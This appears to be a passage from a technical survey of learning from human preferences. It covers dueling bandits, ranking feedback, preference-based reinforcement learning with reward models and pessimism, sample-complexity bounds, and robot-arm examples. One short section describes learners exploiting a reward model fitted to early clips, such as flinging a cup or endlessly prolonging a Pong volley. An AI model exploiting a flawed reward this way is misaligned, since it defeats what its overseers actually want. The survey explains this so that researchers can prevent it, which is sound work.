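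Their choice model averages pairwise probabilities, which amounts to drawing two slots at random and comparing them, so it differs from Plackett-Luce. With five copies of A and five of B, 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain one of each, and the other 20 are split evenly between two copies of A and two copies of B. If A beats B 73.1% of the time, some copy of A wins with probability (25 × 0.731 + 20 × 0.5)/45 = 0.628.

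In general, the learner sees A win with probability α + βP, where P is A's true chance of beating B, β is the share of mixed pairs and α = (1 − β)/2. With k slots, β is k/(2(k − 1)) if k is even and (k + 1)/(2k) if k is odd. This makes β equal to 1 for two slots and 0.6 for six, and it is always above one half. Every option's gap is multiplied by β, so the best option stays the best. The regret is 1/β times the dueling algorithm's regret under these smaller gaps.

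Akash and colleagues use Versatile-DB as the dueling algorithm. If an adversary changes the preferences but one option remains the Condorcet winner, the regret is at most 8√(nT) + 2, about twice the bound for pairs. If the preferences are fixed, the regret is of the order of the sum of ln T/Δ over the other options, and the bound's main term contains 1/β², which can make it up to four times as large as for pairs. Both bounds have the best possible order.

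This shows that having to fill more slots does little harm, but not that showing more options helps. It cannot help much in this choice model, because a selection is equivalent to comparing a random pair where the learner sees only the winner. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that using only two distinct options may waste the opportunity to compare more. A person shown ten clips of two distinct motions would still be comparing only two motions, and would find it tedious.

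They also give an algorithm for finding the Borda winner, which exists even when preferences form a cycle. The algorithm starts by assuming that preferences are fixed, and switches permanently to a more cautious method if later answers differ too much from early ones. To establish a baseline, it first compares every pair many times. With ten options and a million planned rounds, this takes about 22,000 rounds. With 100 options it would take 2.6 million, so the algorithm would run out of rounds before finishing these comparisons.

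### Rankings when values change

An option's value can also change from round to round. In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish respondents who rank options by their current value, such as new customers, from those who rank them by their average value so far, such as long-standing customers with good memories. They study whether the learner's regret, its total shortfall in value compared with the best fixed option, shrinks towards zero when averaged over rounds.

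This is impossible in general with rankings of current value, even with only two options. Suppose A is better than B by 1 in half of the rounds, B is better than A by 0.2 in the other half, and the order of the rounds is random. An error-free respondent ranks A first half the time. If A and B were swapped, the rankings would look the same, but B would be the better choice. The learner cannot tell these two cases apart, so it must lose an average of at least 0.2 per round in one of them.

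Versatile-DB's guarantee for changing preferences does not contradict this, because its regret is based on wins rather than value. A and B each win half the time, so they are equally good by that measure.

If values change slowly, the learner can estimate them from the most recent rankings. Liu and colleagues' algorithm converts the share of these rankings that place option A above option B into a difference in value, then passes the result to an ordinary algorithm for numerical rewards. A respondent who ranks by average value makes the task easier, because the average changes less and less over time. If that respondent ranks every option each round and has a constant, moderate level of noise, low regret is possible even when the current values change quickly.

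| Basis of the ranking | Respondent ranks every option | Respondent ranks only the options shown |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | Possible if values change slowly | Possible if values change slowly |
| Average value so far | Possible without that condition | Possible if values change slowly enough |

All four positive results assume that the noise level stays constant. Even with average values, low regret becomes impossible when the respondent is nearly error-free, because the order then shows which option is ahead but not by how much. The error bound for the estimated values contains the factor τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)², where τ is the noise level (the inverse of the reliability β in the softmax). The factor is about 14 when τ = 1 and about 49 million when τ = 0.1. It also grows without limit as τ increases, because very noisy rankings are uninformative.

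When selections don't show how much better one option is than another, a numerical reward can supply that information. In *m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* (2026), the learner shows a set of options and sees their total reward and which one won. Each option wins with probability proportional to its reward. Suppose three options have rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, for a total of 1.6. The first wins half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If the learner credits 1.6 to the winner and zero to the others each time, the options average 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which are their actual rewards. The total and the winner together therefore give an unbiased estimate of every reward in the set.

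### Queries and time

All these bounds count a query as one round, whether the respondent compares two options or ranks ten. Saha and Gopalan leave open the version in which a query counts for more when the learner requests more preference information.

For robot motions, watching the options can take most of the time. Suppose each clip lasts five seconds and the respondent watches each one once, so two clips take 10 seconds and ten take 50. By the counts for 100 motions, replacing comparisons with selections from ten would cut the number of queries by 44% but make the total viewing time 2.8 times as long. Asking for the top five of each ten would instead take 44% less viewing time than comparisons. If answering a comparison took no extra time, the respondent could spend up to 40 seconds sorting each set of ten before rankings took longer in total than comparisons.

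Showing fewer clips and ranking all of them uses viewing time better than showing more and ranking only the best. When the differences between clips are small, ranking all of six clips provides 7.1 times as much evidence as comparing two, for three times the viewing time. Ranking the top five of ten provides 8.7 times as much evidence as comparing two, for five times the viewing time. These figures assume that people choose fifth place as carefully as first.

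## Reinforcement learning from preferences over trajectories

A bandit learner picks from a list of finished motions, but a robot builds each motion one action at a time. With five possible commands at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion motions, far too many to list. Reinforcement learning avoids listing them by learning what to do in each state. But people find finished motions easiest to judge, so the learner has to work out what their answers imply about single actions.

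### A decision process with preferences

Most reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and every step yields a numerical reward. Wirth and colleagues define a version without the reward. It has six parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of the starting states, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a discount factor that makes later steps count for less, and a function ρ. For any two trajectories, ρ gives the probability that the respondent prefers the first to the second. The learner observes individual answers drawn from ρ but not ρ itself.

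A policy satisfies a preference if it is more likely to produce the preferred trajectory than the other one. Suppose a robot arm goes left of the vase with probability 0.6 and right otherwise, then moves slowly or fast with equal probability. Moving fast spills the cup 10% of the time. The policy produces "left, slow" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and "right, fast, no spill" with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the person prefers "left, slow", the policy satisfies that preference by a margin of 0.12. A policy that always goes left slowly satisfies it by a margin of 1. The learner therefore tries to make the margin as large as possible.

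With many answers, increasing the margin on one can reduce the margin on another, so the learner needs to decide how much weight to give each answer. Answers that involve accidents might deserve extra weight. The methods in Wirth and colleagues' survey weight all answers equally, but most of their queries are about trajectories close to the best so far, which has a similar effect to giving answers about those trajectories more weight.

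### Preferences over actions, states and trajectories

A respondent can compare two actions in the same state, two states, or two trajectories. The easier the question is for the person, the more work it leaves for the learner:

| Options compared | What the respondent must know | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions in one state | Where each action eventually leads | Which action to take there |
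| Two states | How well things can go from each state | Which state to aim for, but not how to reach it |
| Two trajectories | Which finished motion is better | Which motion to favour, but not which steps made it better |

Preferences over actions are useful only if the respondent considers the long run. Going left of the vase may look better at first but leave the arm stuck behind a lamp. If respondents judge only the immediate step, the learner cannot tell whether a slight advantage now outweighs a disadvantage three steps later. Preferences over states have a similar problem, because they do not show whether one visit to an excellent state is worth more than ten visits to a good one.

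A preference over trajectories requires no such foresight, so it is the most common kind. It is also the most general, since a comparison of two actions is a comparison of two trajectories with one step each. But if the trajectories begin in different states, the person may prefer one only because it started in a better state. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle this.

### Learning a policy directly

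In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, proposed learning the policy itself, with no reward in between. They assume that the respondent has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever motion is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting state. The distance between two motions is the sum of the differences between their states and actions at each step. The probability of an answer is then

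P(A over B) = Φ((d(B) − d(A)) / σ)

where d is a motion's expected distance from the target policy's motion, σ is the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model.

Suppose σ = 1 and one candidate policy produces motions at a distance of 1 from A and 2 from B. If this policy were the target, the respondent would prefer A with probability 0.84. For a second candidate, whose motions are at a distance of 2 from A and 1 from B, the probability is 0.16. The answer "A over B" is therefore 5.3 times as likely under the first candidate as under the second.

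The learner keeps a sample of policies, each a list of parameters, drawn according to how well they fit all the answers so far. It draws a new sample after receiving new answers, and the robot uses the most probable policy in it. Wilson and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, including balancing a bicycle and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. In the car task, 50 carefully chosen queries worked as well as more than 500 random ones.

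These were favourable conditions, because the respondent was a program that had access to a good policy and answered using the same distance formula. A real person may like two very different motions equally. If the target policy passes the vase on the left, the formula treats an equally good motion on the right as poor. Wirth and colleagues add that a meaningful distance is hard to define for many problems, especially when the state has many dimensions.

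### Learning which action is better

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, learn a preference relation between actions, which is label ranking with states as the contexts. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Sample some states. In each one, try every available action, and follow the current policy from then on.
2. Have the respondent compare the resulting trajectories. The action that began the better trajectory wins.
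3. Train a classifier for each pair of actions to predict the winner from the state's features.
4. Make a new policy that takes the action with the most votes in each state.

The respondent sees what the current policy does after each action, so they don't have to imagine the best possible follow-up. In the next round, they judge each action by what the improved policy does after it.

The learner stores only the classifiers, which rank actions within a state but do not score states or trajectories. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013) points out that each answer updates only one pair of actions in one state, so the method needs many answers. With four actions there are six pairs, so covering 100 states takes 600 comparisons before the policy first changes. The method also requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which a physical robot often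 cannot do.

### Learning a score for trajectories

With a learned utility, which scores trajectories, the learner can evaluate new motions without asking about each one. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) develops such a method with robot swarms in mind, where an engineer can recognise good collective behaviour but cannot write a reward for a single robot.

The policies are small neural networks, and a slight change to a network's weights can make a robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right. The learner therefore scores behaviour rather than network weights. It clusters similar combinations of sensor readings and motor commands, and describes a trajectory by the share of time spent in each cluster. The learner uses RankSVM to fit the utility, which is a weighted sum of these shares.

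The respondent compares each new trajectory with the best one so far. To find the next candidate, the learner searches for a policy with a high expected utility after the respondent has chosen between the two. Suppose the weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally plausible for the cup, and path A, with features (0, 1), is the best so far. A compromise path with features (0.6, 0.6) has a return of 1.8 under both sets of weights, while path B, with features (1, 0), averages 1.5. But if the respondent can keep the better of A and the new path, offering B gives an average of 2 and offering the compromise gives 1.9, so the learner offers B. Computing this average over all plausible weights would take too long, so *APRIL* uses one representative set of weights for each possible answer.

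On the car task and a simulated cancer treatment, *APRIL* needed about 15 answers to match an inverse reinforcement learning method that started with an expert demonstration. Programs gave these answers without errors, and both tasks had simple measures of success. Although the method needs few answers, it requires a lot of simulation, because the learner has to try out many candidate policies between queries.

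### Which step earned the preference

An answer about a whole trajectory does not show which step the person liked. Suppose each motion has two steps, passing the vase on one side and then putting the cup down. The person prefers a motion that goes left and lands gently to one that goes right and lands abruptly. One possible reward gives a point for going left, and another gives a point for landing gently:

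| Motion | Return if left earns 1 | Return if gentle earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left, gentle | 1 | 1 |
| Right, abrupt | 0 | 0 |
| Left, abrupt | 1 | 0 |
| Right, gentle | 0 | 1 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, both rewards give the person's answer a probability of 0.731, so repeating the query cannot distinguish them. Comparing "left, abrupt" with "right, gentle" can, because the two rewards predict opposite answers.

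Without that query, the learner needs an assumption to choose among rewards that fit the original comparison equally well. A common choice is to penalise the squares of the rewards, which favours spreading credit evenly. The rewards that minimise this penalty while keeping the difference of 1 between the two original motions are 0.25 each for "left" and "gentle", and −0.25 each for "right" and "abrupt". The learner then predicts a 50% chance of either answer to the new query. If the person cares only about the landing, this prediction is wrong, but it does reflect that the learner can't yet tell which feature matters.

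Fitting a step reward by maximum likelihood also spreads credit evenly at first. If the model gives the respondent's answer probability P, the loss pushes up the reward of every step in the preferred trajectory by the same amount, proportional to 1 − P, and pushes down the reward of every step in the other. Over many answers, the effects on features that occur equally often in preferred and rejected trajectories tend to cancel out. Going left and landing gently can therefore receive different rewards only if they sometimes occur separately.

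Other ties don't matter for judging finished motions but affect how easily the robot learns. Suppose one reward gives 10 points when the cup reaches the table. Another gives a point for each tenth of the distance covered and takes it back if the cup moves away. Every motion from the same start to the table earns 10 points under either reward, so answers about completed motions cannot distinguish them. But with the second reward, the robot can learn after a single step whether it is going the right way. Comparing short segments from the middle of a motion can break this tie, since a preference for the segment with more progress is evidence for the second reward.

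Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted preference between two segments of equal length. It can still change a robot's behaviour if a run ends when the robot falls over, because a positive constant increases the incentive to stay upright and a negative one increases the incentive to fall quickly. Engineers can avoid this by making all runs the same length.

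Some learners do not assign credit to individual steps. *APRIL* uses only a score for each trajectory and searches through whole policies. But Wirth and colleagues note that a search that ignores the order of events usually takes more trials. Wirth and Fürnkranz had earlier tried using probabilities to divide the credit. When two trajectories pass through the same state and take different actions there, their method estimates the chance that this difference caused the preference, so one preference can update several states.

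A step reward also assumes that the person judges each step using only information in the robot's state. If they penalise the robot for knocking the vase earlier, but the state does not record the knock, no reward for the current step can reproduce their answers.

### The 2017 loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined a step reward with deep neural networks. Three processes run at the same time:

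1. A policy network acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the predicted reward.
2. The system cuts segments of one or two seconds from the recent trajectories and sends pairs of them to a person as video clips. The person picks one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
3. A reward network, which predicts the reward of each step, learns from the stored answers by maximising their Bradley-Terry likelihood.

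The method modifies the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that 10% of answers are random, so the predicted probability of an answer never falls below 5%. This makes accidental answers affect training much less. If the reward model scores one segment 10 points higher and the person picks the other, the plain formula adds 10 to the loss, while the modified one adds only 3. The system also averages three reward networks trained on different samples of the answers, and usually asks people to compare pairs on which the networks disagree.

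The segments generally begin in different states because they come from different points in the policy's behavior. Christiano and colleagues therefore told respondents to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the robot or game had reached its starting state. This instruction matches a model that adds up the rewards within each segment.

The tasks used simulated robots and Atari games:

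| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight control tasks, such as running and reaching | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Good in some games, poor in others |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Two-legged runner moving on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Mostly kept level |

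The contractors answered a query in three to five seconds on average, and each of the first two kinds of task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. In the Atari runs, the queried segments made up about 0.5% of the 50 million steps. At the United States minimum wage, the answers for one game cost about $36 and the computing cost $25, so cutting queries further would have saved little.

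In most control tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as error-free answers from a program to equally useful. Sometimes they were better. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent scored higher than one trained on the game's own points because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, not just the final outcome. But in Qbert, the agent trained with human answers failed to complete the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

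The evidence is weaker than it may appear from the table. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, and the researchers answered the queries for the three new behaviours and two of the control tasks. The contractors also received written rules for judging behaviour. For the one-legged robot, they were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. The experiments therefore show that a learner can recover a goal that people have agreed to judge by, but they provide weaker evidence about goals people choose for themselves.

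A further test by Christiano and colleagues supports using comparisons even when accurate scores are available. They trained the reward network on each segment's true return instead of on comparisons. In the control tasks this worked much worse, probably because returns varied widely in size and were hard to predict. In Atari, where the system had reduced the rewards to little more than their signs, neither method was consistently better.

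"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also found that a longer clip taught the learner more than a single frame, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what was happening even in a very short clip, so the best length was the shortest one at which this initial time no longer made up most of the time spent judging.

### Why the queries must continue

Suppose an untrained arm barely moves, so people prefer whichever early clip shows more movement. A reward model fitted only to these clips may give its highest reward to the fastest motion, because no clip showed motion that fast for people to reject. A policy trained on this reward model would then fling the cup across the room.

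Ordinary classification assumes that new examples resemble the training examples. Optimising a policy breaks this assumption because the policy moves towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same volley endlessly. Asking people about the agent's current behaviour as it trains lets them correct such mistakes.

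In the control tasks, the system collected a quarter of its answers on clips from an untrained policy. It then gradually requested answers less often, reaching half the initial rate after two million steps, which left some answers for behaviour that only appeared later. In Atari, the reward networks trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old clips would not outweigh new ones.

Updating the reward model makes training harder because the policy has to learn from a changing reward. Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate such changes and, for the simulated robots, adjusted a bonus for varied actions to keep the policy exploring. PEBBLE, a later method, recalculates the rewards of old experience after each update so that the robot can keep learning from it.

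Demonstrations can provide better clips at the start of training. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent on human demonstrations, then added the demonstrations to the preference data, assuming that people would always prefer them to the agent's own trajectories. This assumption is reasonable early on, but if the person spilled the cup while demonstrating and the robot no longer did, the data would wrongly rank the demonstration above the robot's trajectory.

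### Skipping the reward model

Contrastive Preference Learning (2023) trains a policy on preferences without fitting a reward or running reinforcement learning. It assumes that people judge a segment by how good its actions were as choices, not by the reward collected along the way. An action's advantage measures how good a choice the action was. It equals the long-run value of taking the action minus the value of the state in which it is taken.

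In a form of reinforcement learning that pays the policy for keeping its actions varied, the best policy π takes action a in state s with probability exp(advantage/α), where α sets how varied the actions are. The advantage therefore equals α ln π(a|s). The learner can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward:

P(A over B) = exp(Σ_A α ln π(a|s)) / (exp(Σ_A α ln π(a|s)) + exp(Σ_B α ln π(a|s)))

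Each sum is over the steps of one segment and omits discounting for simplicity. The policy is now the only unknown, so fitting the model to the answers trains the policy directly.

Suppose α = 1, and the policy gives the two actions in segment A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and the two in segment B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If the person prefers A, training raises the probabilities of A's actions relative to B's.

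Only the ratio of the products matters, so products of 0.04 and 0.01 fit the answer equally well, even though the policy would then mostly choose actions that appear in neither segment. Contrastive Preference Learning counters this by multiplying the rejected segment's sum by a number below 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, the predicted chance of preferring A is 0.56 for the original products and 0.29 for the smaller ones, so training favours a policy that stays close to the recorded actions.

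The assumption about what people judge can change which clip should be preferred. Suppose one clip shows a cup moving steadily towards a distant table, and another shows a cup that starts beside the table and drifts slightly away. If the reward is closeness to the table, the second clip has the higher return, but the first contains the better choices. In the 2017 experiments, respondents were told to judge something closer to return. For an arm reaching for a target, for example, they had to consider how close it stayed throughout the clip. Such answers may not suit a method that interprets them as comparisons of advantage.

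A direct method avoids the errors of a separate reward model and the difficulty of optimising against it. It can also learn entirely from recorded segments, without a simulator. But the person's answers still do not cover states that only the trained policy reaches, so the robot may need to ask about those states. The method also produces only a policy, which a robot with a different arm may be unable to use. A step reward that depends on where the cup goes, not on how the joints move, could train a new policy for that arm without asking the person more questions.

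## How many preferences reinforcement learning needs

Christiano and colleagues found that 700 answers were enough to train each of their simulated robots, but they learned this only by running the experiment. A theorem can give such a number in advance if its assumptions hold. Theorems about preference-based reinforcement learning separately count the trajectories the robot runs and the answers the person gives.

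### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believed was the field's first regret guarantee. They had in mind problems such as human-robot interaction, where running the robot can cost as much as asking the question. Their learner starts without knowing the rewards or the dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. It keeps a probability distribution over both, and each round goes as follows:

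1. Draw one set of dynamics and one set of rewards from these distributions, and compute the best policy for that draw.
2. Make a fresh draw and compute a second policy.
3. Run both policies and ask which trajectory the person prefers.
4. Update the dynamics by counting which states followed which actions, and update the rewards by Bayesian linear regression.

The regression assigns credit to individual steps. Its input is the difference between how often the two trajectories took each action in each state, and its target is +½ or −½, depending on which trajectory was preferred. In the earlier example, "left, gentle" was preferred to "right, abrupt", and both routes led to the same landing state. With a standard setting, the regression estimates rewards of 0.1 each for "left" and "gentle", and −0.1 each for "right" and "abrupt".

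The learner's random draws still often differ on which is better, "left, abrupt" or "right, gentle", so it eventually runs one of each. If the person prefers "right, gentle", the estimates become 0 for both sides of the vase, 0.2 for "gentle" and −0.2 for "abrupt".

With S states, A actions and T steps in total, the expected regret grows like S√(2AT log A) in the long run. The proof divides each round's squared regret by the information the round provides about the best policy. This ratio eventually stays below SA/2, and the total information to be gained is limited, so large regrets cannot continue forever.

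The guarantee requires the return to be a sum of step rewards. It also requires the probability of preferring one trajectory to another to rise linearly with the difference in their returns, rather than follow the logistic curve. Because the result holds only in the long run, it does not establish how many comparisons are enough. Even if we ignore this limitation and apply the formula to a problem with 6 states, 2 actions and 20-step trajectories, its value falls below the worst possible regret only after about 4,000 comparisons.

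The algorithm did better in simulation than its theorem suggests. On three small tasks, with programs giving all the answers, it clearly beat an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz and came close to a learner that saw the true rewards. In one task, slightly noisy answers worked better than nearly error-free ones, because the nearly error-free answers made it harder for the learner to abandon a policy that earned a small, easy reward.

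### A bound for any number of rounds

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, proved a bound that uses the logistic curve and holds after any number of rounds. They score a trajectory by a weighted sum of d features of the whole motion, so a feature can record an earlier knock to the vase even if the state does not.

If the learner knows the dynamics, regret grows like d√T over T comparisons, regardless of the number of states. If it has to learn them, the bound gains terms that grow with the numbers of states and actions. (The paper's abstract and its theorem give different versions of these terms.)

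The algorithm chooses pairs of policies by the same rule that MaxInP uses for pairs of options, but a policy may need to depend on the whole history. With two states, two actions and five steps, there are 1,024 deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and step, and about 10²⁰⁵ that can depend on the history. Searching all of them is impossible, although an engineer could apply the same rule to a short list of candidate policies.

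### Turning answers into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how to run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on preferences. They place an interface between the algorithm and the person, and it works like this:

1. Run a random policy once and keep the result as a reference trajectory.
2. Whenever the algorithm needs the return of a new trajectory, check whether all the reward functions that fit the answers so far roughly agree on how much better it is than the reference. If they do, supply that difference without asking anyone.
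3. If they disagree, ask the person to compare the two trajectories many times, and convert the share of wins into a difference in return. A share of 73.1%, for example, means a difference of 1. Then discard the reward functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm needs no more trajectories than it would with true rewards. The number of answers it needs depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate the rewards must be, but not on how many trajectories it runs.

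This becomes impractical at step 3. Measuring a difference of 1 to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,950 repetitions of the same comparison. If a person gave the same answer every time, the estimated difference would be infinite.

For small problems whose states can be listed, Wang and colleagues give a bound on the order of H²S²A²/(α²ε²) answers, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the acceptable shortfall in return and α the smallest slope of the logistic curve. With 6 states, 2 actions, 20 steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, coming within 2 of the best return would need about 370,000 answers and 24,000 trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

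In those answers, people compare the immediate rewards of single actions. If they compare whole trajectories instead, returns can differ by 20. The curve is almost flat there, so 1/α² alone is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a more local measure of the slope could replace α. The 2026 bandit papers by Ben Yahmed and by Zhang did something similar when they removed the exponential factor from the main term of their bounds.

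### When the order of trajectories is not enough

In a bandit problem, knowing the order of the options is enough to choose the best one. But a policy can produce different trajectories on different runs, so the learner also has to know how much better one trajectory is than another.

Suppose a robot that moves fast makes a perfect delivery half the time and spills half the time, while one that moves slowly always makes a mediocre delivery. An error-free respondent always prefers perfect to mediocre and mediocre to spilled. The robot should move fast if the returns for perfect, mediocre and spilled deliveries are 1, 0 and −0.5, but slowly if they are 0.5, 0 and −1. The respondent gives the same answers in both cases, so no number of answers can show which speed is better.

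A learner can infer the distances from noise only if it knows how noise depends on them. Wang and colleagues construct an example in which knowing every preference probability exactly does not determine the best action, because two different curves fit those probabilities. The curves imply different best actions when the better outcome of the gamble has a probability between about 0.60 and 0.62. (The probabilities printed in the paper, 0.39 and 0.61, appear to be swapped.) The possible loss in this example is tiny, so an approximately correct curve may be good enough in practice.

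### Preferences that do not come from a reward

A household's pooled answers can form a cycle, which no reward function can fit. Wang and colleagues instead look for the von Neumann winner, here a policy that has at least an even chance of being preferred to any other policy. They find it by treating the problem as a game between two players, each controlling its own copy of the robot.

If people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is, each player can run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may change. The player whose trajectory wins gets a reward of 1 at the last step and the other gets 0, much as in Versatile-DB.

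For the problem with 6 states and 20 steps, finding a policy that no other policy beats more than 55% of the time takes on the order of 58 million comparisons. When five features replace the list of states, the paper's bound is about 10³⁰ comparisons. These results show that learning is possible even when preferences form cycles, but the numbers are too large to use in planning an experiment. When people judge the whole trajectory, the method has to search over all plausible dynamics and preferences together.

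### When feedback comes only at the end

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study learners that observe a trajectory's return but not the rewards for individual steps. They extend their main result to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

When the return lies between 0 and 1, the learner needs on the order of C·d·H³/ε² trajectories. Here d measures the complexity of the functions the learner fits, and C is the coverability, which is low if a single distribution over states and actions can cover everything the candidate policies do. C never exceeds the number of state-action pairs and can be small even in a huge state space. The bound for comparisons has the same form, with an additional constant that depends on how noisy the answers are.

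To collect data, the robot follows its current policy for the first step and a fixed reference policy after that. It then follows the current policy for two steps, then three, and so on. The person compares each resulting trajectory with one from the reference policy alone.

The learner chooses its reward and value functions together, looking for a pair that fits the data and predicts a high return. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that fitting a reward first and then exploring with it can fail however many trajectories the learner collects, because a wrong reward can keep the robot in a region where it learns nothing new. The joint search is hard to compute in general. With return feedback, they found a much simpler version for problems where an action always has the same effect in a given state, as in many simulators.

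They also prove that learning from feedback at the end can take exponentially more trajectories than learning from feedback at every step. In a two-step problem with known dynamics, a learner that sees each step's reward needs about d²/ε² trajectories, while one that sees only the total needs a number exponential in d. The second learner's problem is as hard as finding a hidden direction when almost every action gives the same return. Preferences don't remove this difficulty, because a comparison contains less information than the two returns.

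This limits the claim that learning from preferences is no harder than learning from rewards. Wang and colleagues' bounds for whole trajectories depend on a measure of the return function's complexity, which is enormous for functions like this one.

### Why a good fit can give a bad policy

When the learner can ask more questions, it can be optimistic about motions it is unsure about, because trying a bad one soon reveals that it is bad. With a fixed dataset, the learner gets no new feedback to correct an estimate that is too optimistic.

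Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of cup path A with path B, but only one of A with C. C has a 12% chance of winning that comparison, although its return is 2 lower than A's. If it does win, the best-fitting weights match all 1,001 answers very well but strongly penalize clearance, so a robot choosing among the three paths picks C. The average loss is 0.12 × 2 = 0.24, and more comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

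Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a policy based on the maximum-likelihood reward can fall short of the best policy however large the dataset is. In one problem with four actions, the expected shortfall is always at least 0.1.

Their remedy is pessimism. The learner scores each policy by the lowest return, relative to a common reference, that is plausible given the data, and picks the highest-scoring policy. With A as the reference, A scores 0. B's estimated return is 1 lower than A's, and its 95% range is narrow after 1,000 comparisons, so it scores about −1.1. C won its only comparison, but that could easily be luck, so by the same standard it scores about −2.9. The learner chooses A. If B had clearly been better than A, it would have scored above zero and the learner would have chosen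 it.

The lowest plausible return is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point out that keeping the trained policy close to the one that produced the data, as chatbot developers do, has a similar effect.

### Data coverage

With n comparisons and d features, the pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most of order √(d/n) times a coverage term, which depends on how well the feature differences in the data cover the difference between the best policy and the reference. The data need not cover bad policies. If it does not cover the best policy, the same guarantee holds relative to any policy it does cover. The result extends to trajectories by summing the features over the steps.

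For example, suppose the robot could also take a fast path D that is clear of obstacles, with features (1, 1), and A is again the reference. If every comparison is between A and B, the coverage term is 1 for B and infinite for D. If half of the comparisons are between A and C instead, the term rises to 1.4 for B but falls to 2 for D, even though nobody has judged D. The number of answers needed grows with the square of this term, so with this split D needs about twice as many as B.

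### Full rankings or pairs

Zhu and colleagues also compare the full Plackett-Luce likelihood with rank breaking, and prove that both give a good policy when combined with pessimism. For rankings of K options, their finite-sample bound is worse for the full likelihood because it contains a factor of K⁴, which they attribute to a loose proof.

When the options are almost equally good, the large-sample formulas imply that a learner that splits each ranking into pairs needs about 4% more rankings for the same accuracy with three options, 10% more with six and 15% more with ten. Overconfidence is a bigger problem, especially for a pessimistic learner, which relies on its estimates of uncertainty. A learner that treats the 15 pairs from a ranking of six options as independent calculates uncertainty ranges that should be about 1.5 times as wide.

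Wang and colleagues prove that rankings of K trajectories can reduce the number of queries by a factor of about K. They do this by filling half of the places in each ranking with copies of one trajectory and half with copies of another, then treating the copies as separate comparisons. However, they doubt that a person would rank identical copies independently.

### Planning a robot experiment

The worst-case constants are too loose for planning even in the simplest problem. Suppose someone answers 100 queries, half comparing A with B and half comparing A with C, and the robot must then choose between A and D. If the unspecified constant in Zhu and colleagues' bound is 1, the bound limits the shortfall to about 11, but the best and worst of the four paths differ by only 3.

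An ordinary standard error is far more useful. D's true advantage over A is 1, and the estimate of that advantage after these 100 answers has a standard error of 0.54, so a learner that picks the option with the higher estimate would wrongly choose A about 3% of the time. A pessimistic learner with 95% ranges is better protected against lucky wins, but it would stay with A about half the time.

The coverage term is also useful because an engineer can calculate it from the planned queries before anyone answers them. Calculating it requires known features and a simulator or model that predicts what each policy will do. When a neural network must also learn the features, neither calculation applies directly.

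The algorithms in these proofs also differ from the ones most roboticists run. According to *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024), most of the theory covers methods that estimate the value of actions. That paper instead analyses policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, as Christiano and colleagues' learners did. It offers an explanation of why these methods can work with little human feedback.

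## Choosing which robot trajectories to compare

Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study answered only about 40 queries in half an hour. Much of the research on robot rewards therefore takes the features as known and concentrates on learning as much as possible from each answer. One rule, based on bisection, is to choose queries whose possible answers are about equally likely under the learner's current estimate. That rule has a serious flaw when the respondent's answers are noisy.

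### Building a query from scratch

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out to learn how people want a car to drive. Their learner treats the return as a weighted sum of features and keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the weights. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, describes each round in detail:

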